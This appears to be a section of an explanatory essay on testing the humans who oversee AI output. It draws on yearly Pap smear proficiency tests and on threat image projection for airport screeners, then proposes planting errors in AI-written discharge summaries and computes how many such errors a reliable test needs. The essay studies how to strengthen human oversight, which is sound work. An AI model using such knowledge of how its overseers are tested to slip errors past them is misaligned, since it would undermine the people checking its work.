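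The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and calls for compulsory practice without AI. Such practice could preserve the skill of doing the job, but overseers also need to practise judging the AI's output, which is a different task. Employers would also have to make sure that nobody used AI during the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite an explicit warning.

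## Could the law test overseers directly instead of asking for a credential?

In the United States, everyone who reads Pap smears must pass a yearly test on slides with known answers, even if they have a medical licence. Airports continually test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to the luggage scans they check. In both jobs, people with higher test scores tend to do better at work, though the link is loose. The same approach could work for overseers of AI systems if experts can agree on what counts as an error.

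### Ten slides a year

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for signs of cancer. A cytotechnologist, who has specialised training but no medical degree, usually searches the slide first. A pathologist, a physician who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue, then interprets anything suspicious. Both must pass a yearly federal test under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). *Pap proficiency testing* (Crothers, Blond and Chmara, 2014) calls the test "unique in medicine" because no other US rule makes licensed physicians pass a yearly federal test in a skill they have already trained in. The requirement was still in force in August 2026, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a web page from CMS, the agency that enforces it.

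The procedure is in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations:

1. Each person examines ten slides in at most two hours and needs a score of 90%.
2. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days.
3. After a second failure, the person must have remedial training, and the laboratory must re-examine every slide they read until they score 90% on a 20-slide test.
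4. After a third failure, the person must stop reading slides immediately. They may resume only after at least 35 hours of formal courses and a pass on another 20-slide test.

A laboratory that doesn't enforce these rules can lose its permission to examine Pap smears.

Three certified pathologists must agree on the right answer for each slide, and a biopsy must confirm any cancer or precancerous change. Under the scoring rules in the eCFR, a correct answer earns 10 points, but calling a high-grade lesion or a cancer normal loses 5, so someone who does this once and gets the other nine slides right fails with 85. A pathologist who mistakes one normal slide for cancer gets no points for it and can still pass with 90.

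The table compares pass rates for 2005, the first year of national testing, with those for 2025. The rates come from *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* and CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 93% | 97% |
| Pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist | 90% | 97% |
| Pathologists who work without one | 67% | 84% |

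In 2005, a third of the pathologists who normally worked alone failed the test, although they held the same kind of licence as their colleagues. The other pathologists had an advantage, because they could take the test on slides that a cytotechnologist had already searched and marked. Cytotechnologists had no such help, yet they did far better than the pathologists who worked alone. This is partly because their scoring is more lenient, giving them full marks for recognising a lesion without grading it.

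Some of the improvement since 2005 may come from weak readers leaving. Crothers, Blond and Chmara think the test has discouraged pathologists who work alone from reading smears. They also note that over 99% of people pass within three attempts and that there is no solid evidence that the test improves patient care.

Such a high pass rate could mean that nearly everyone is competent, but a ten-slide test would also let many weak readers through. Each set needs at least one slide with a high-grade lesion or cancer. In a set with only one, a reader who misses one in five such slides has an 80% chance of getting it right, and a 96% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts at the test.

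In *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999) re-examined slides from 40,245 women that 81 screeners had already read. They found a rank correlation of 0.24 between the screeners' performance at work and their scores on a ten-slide test, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in rank. Scores on such a short test depend heavily on luck, so a longer test would probably have predicted performance better.

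The screeners in that study had classified 15% of the high-grade lesions as normal. In the national tests of 2006 and 2007, test-takers made this mistake on about 1% of slides with high-grade lesions or cancer, according to *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2014). Readers may have improved in the meantime, but the test was also easier than the job. The College used only slides that at least 90% of earlier participants had classified correctly, which removed many of the difficult cases that readers see at work.

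### Fake threats in real luggage

A system called threat image projection tests airport screeners while they work. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without the added image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and many must then recertify before they return to screening.

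In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fake threats. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a weak one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck.

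When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested, and reaching that took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481. These numbers don't transfer directly to Pap smears, but they suggest that ten slides are far too few to decide whether someone may keep working.

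The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of these in the 1,184 covert tests analysed. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real ones, so a screener who scores 90% on the fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of the real items.

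Screeners' average scores rose over the four years, which made it harder to tell the screeners apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. The records also contain no usable false alarm rate because the system counted every bag a screener rejected, including those with oversized bottles of shampoo. The researchers therefore could not calculate d′.

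In the UK, people who read mammograms for the national breast-screening programme take a test called PERFORMS. They read sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and compare their results with those of other readers. The sets contain far more cancers than everyday screening, so the results can overstate the share of cancers a reader finds at work, as in the laboratory session run by Evans and colleagues.

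### Checklist or empirical test?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of what an inspector could tick off on a checklist: the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and the system has a stop button. An empirical test would instead record whether overseers who monitor the system for a set time notice its errors, step in when necessary and correct its decisions accurately.

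The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had been trained in AI and would probably have satisfied the checklist's training item, but planted errors still lowered their scores. A checklist does cost little, though, and an inspector could complete one in an afternoon. Empirical tests need people who can design studies and interpret the results, and a result from one hospital may not apply to the next. It is also unclear how often an organisation would have to repeat the tests.

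The paper suggests combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it could miss the most worrying cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A hospital with trained staff and a working stop button would pass the checklist even if its overseers missed every overdose. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

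Some questions have no agreed answer to test against. Suppose a recruitment tool selects the same share of men and women but rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. It meets one definition of fairness but not another. Someone would have to decide which definition counts before an overseer could be scored on noticing unfair results.

### A test for people who check discharge summaries

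A hospital whose staff check AI-written discharge summaries could run a test like this:

1. The hospital draws real summaries from the current version of the system, including long and complicated ones.
2. At least two specialists compare each summary with the full patient record. They correct any errors they find and discard summaries they can't agree on. Otherwise an overseer who spotted a real error could receive a false alarm for it.
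3. The specialists plant one error in some of the summaries and record its kind, such as a wrong dosing frequency, a missing allergy or a wrong reason for a change of medicine. Where possible, they copy errors that the system has actually made.
4. They make harmless edits to the correct summaries too, so that an odd phrase or a change of style does not reveal which ones contain an error.
5. The overseer reads the mixture in the usual software, with the usual time limit and access to records, without knowing how many summaries are wrong.
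6. For each flag, the overseer marks the problem and explains it, and gets credit only if this matches the planted error.
7. The hospital calculates the detection rate, the false alarm rate and d′, and lists the misses by kind.
8. It repeats the test with new summaries whenever the model changes, because the new version may make different errors.

The hospital could borrow unequal penalties from the Pap smear test and fail anyone who misses a potentially fatal dose, however well they do on the rest. Someone who misses a wrong date for a follow-up appointment might lose only a few points.

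If the hospital plants errors in everyday work, as airports do, it must make sure none reaches a patient. The software could hold back every summary with a planted error and replace it with the correct version after the overseer has decided.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose an overseer finds 18 of 20 planted errors. That is a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. An overseer with a true rate of 68% would have about a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more, and one with a true rate of 99% would have a similarly small chance of finding 18 or fewer. The hospital can't tell whether this person misses as many as one error in three or as few as one in a hundred.

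The results for each kind of error are even less certain. If the 20 errors include four missing allergies and the overseer finds all four, the interval for that kind still runs from 40% to 100%.

A pass mark of 90% would let some weak overseers through and fail some good ones. The table shows the chance of passing with 20 planted errors and with 100.

| True detection rate | Finds at least 18 of 20 | Finds at least 90 of 100 |
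|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | Practically 0% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 95% | 92% | 99% |

Even the short test would fail nearly everyone who finds only 60% of errors, but it is much worse at separating overseers who find 80% from those who find 90%. Resits weaken it further, because an overseer with a true rate of 80% has about a 50% chance of passing at least one of three short tests.

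A regulator might want evidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors. If the overseer makes no mistakes in the test, the number of planted errors, n, must satisfy:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An overseer who misses exactly 5% of errors has a 0.95^n chance of catching n in a row, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Catching 59 errors in a row therefore shows with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5%. If the test allows one miss, it needs 93 errors. Showing with the same confidence that the overseer misses fewer than 1% takes 299 catches in a row.

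Even an overseer who catches 99% of errors would fail 45% of the time if the standard were 59 catches in a row. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally difficult. If they aren't, catching 59 easy ones would reveal little about whether the overseer would catch a subtle one.

A test needs enough correct summaries to measure how often the overseer raises false alarms. If the overseer wrongly flags 10 of 200 correct summaries, the false alarm rate is 5%, with a confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0%. Reading 20 faulty and 200 correct summaries would take 11 hours at three minutes each.

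### Time and money

Eleven hours per overseer is a lot for a hospital that may have to repeat the test after every update. Hiding the errors in normal work would save most of that time, because the overseer has to read the correct summaries anyway. But an overseer who reads 50 summaries a day, one of them with a planted error, would need 59 working days to encounter 59 errors. That is nearly three months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

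A hospital with ten overseers could pool their results and have 59 in six days. The pooled figure would show whether the group catches most errors, but not which of the ten needs training. The hospital could also tell from it if a new version of the model made errors that the staff could not see.

Hospitals that use the same system could share test sets, much as US laboratories use tests from two approved organisations. The supplier already knows many of the system's failures and could provide examples with little effort, but it would have an incentive to pick easy ones, so an independent body would be a safer source.

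Setting up such a scheme could take years. In 1988, the US government adopted a requirement to test Pap smear readers, but only one state had put it into practice before 2005, according to *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006). Pap smear readers are also much easier to test than AI overseers, because thousands of people perform nearly the same task, the answers fall into four categories, and a ten-year-old slide is still useful if its stain has not faded. A small employer with an unusual AI tool might have two overseers and no specialist who could prepare a test.

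### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

An error that a specialist invents may be easier to spot than one the system makes. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which screeners considered about a third of the projected threats unrealistic. In their own results, though, the scores still helped to predict who would find real weapons. A test with invented errors can therefore identify weak overseers even if it exaggerates how much everyone catches.

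To find out how much it exaggerates, the hospital could have specialists recheck some summaries that overseers have already approved, roughly as Keenlyside and colleagues did with Pap smears. This takes a lot of rereading when errors are rare. The overseer from the first section approves 939 of 1,000 summaries, and eight of those are wrong, so a specialist would have to reread about 2,350 approved summaries to find 20 misses. The hospital probably couldn't do this for every overseer, but it could do it occasionally to check whether the planted errors are realistic.

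The difficulty of individual items matters as well. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* objects that three pathologists could agree on a slide that other competent readers would find ambiguous. It cites a workshop in which 67% of participants correctly classified one low-grade slide, while 92% and 94% correctly classified two others with the same diagnosis. The paper comes from professional bodies that represent the people who have to take the test, but its objection is reasonable. It proposes trying out each slide on many readers before using it in the test. An AI test should do the same with its items, but it should keep some errors that a large minority misses, or it will become easier than the job.

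### Do people behave differently when they know about the test?

People may read more carefully in an examination, or they may flag more outputs to avoid failing. The Pap smear scoring gives readers a reason to flag more, because anyone who misses a cancer automatically fails. Crothers, Booth and colleagues compared answers from the national tests with answers from an educational programme that preceded them. Readers called 1.0% of ordinary normal slides high-grade or cancerous in the programme and 1.4% in the tests.

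Across all kinds of normal slides, however, pathologists made this mistake less often in the tests (0.8% compared with 1.2%), and the rate for cytotechnologists barely changed. The tests contained far fewer slides showing tissue repair, which readers are especially likely to mistake for cancer, so these rates are not clear evidence that people became more accurate. The penalty seems to have had at most a small effect on false alarms.

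Planting unannounced errors in everyday work gives overseers less opportunity to behave differently when tested, though they will still know that some errors are planted. The feedback could also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it added no image. An overseer who flagged a dose and learned it was not planted might likewise dismiss the suspicion without checking the prescription. The hospital could prevent this by having the overseer complete the check before the software reveals whether the dose was planted.

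The professional bodies also objected that the Pap smear test separates people from the colleagues and computer-assisted tools they normally use. A test of AI oversight could make the same mistake, so it should let overseers use an AI critic or phone the prescriber if they can normally do so. The result would then measure the overseer and these aids together, and the hospital would also have to repeat the test when the critic changes.

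### Errors that no expert would recognise

Specialists can plant only errors that they understand, but they can also test overseers on errors that experts once missed and that have since come to light. Radiologists could read a mammogram on which the first reader missed a cancer found the following year, and mathematicians could check one of the flawed published arguments that Axiom's formalization exposed. If few experts find such an error without help, that is a reason to rely less on their approval.

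A test built from known errors can't show whether an overseer would catch errors that nobody has discovered yet. An overseer could catch 59 known errors in a row and miss a new kind every time it appeared. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because someone who misses familiar errors is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones. Ordinary professional exams have the same limitation, since examiners can't ask about mistakes they don't know exist.
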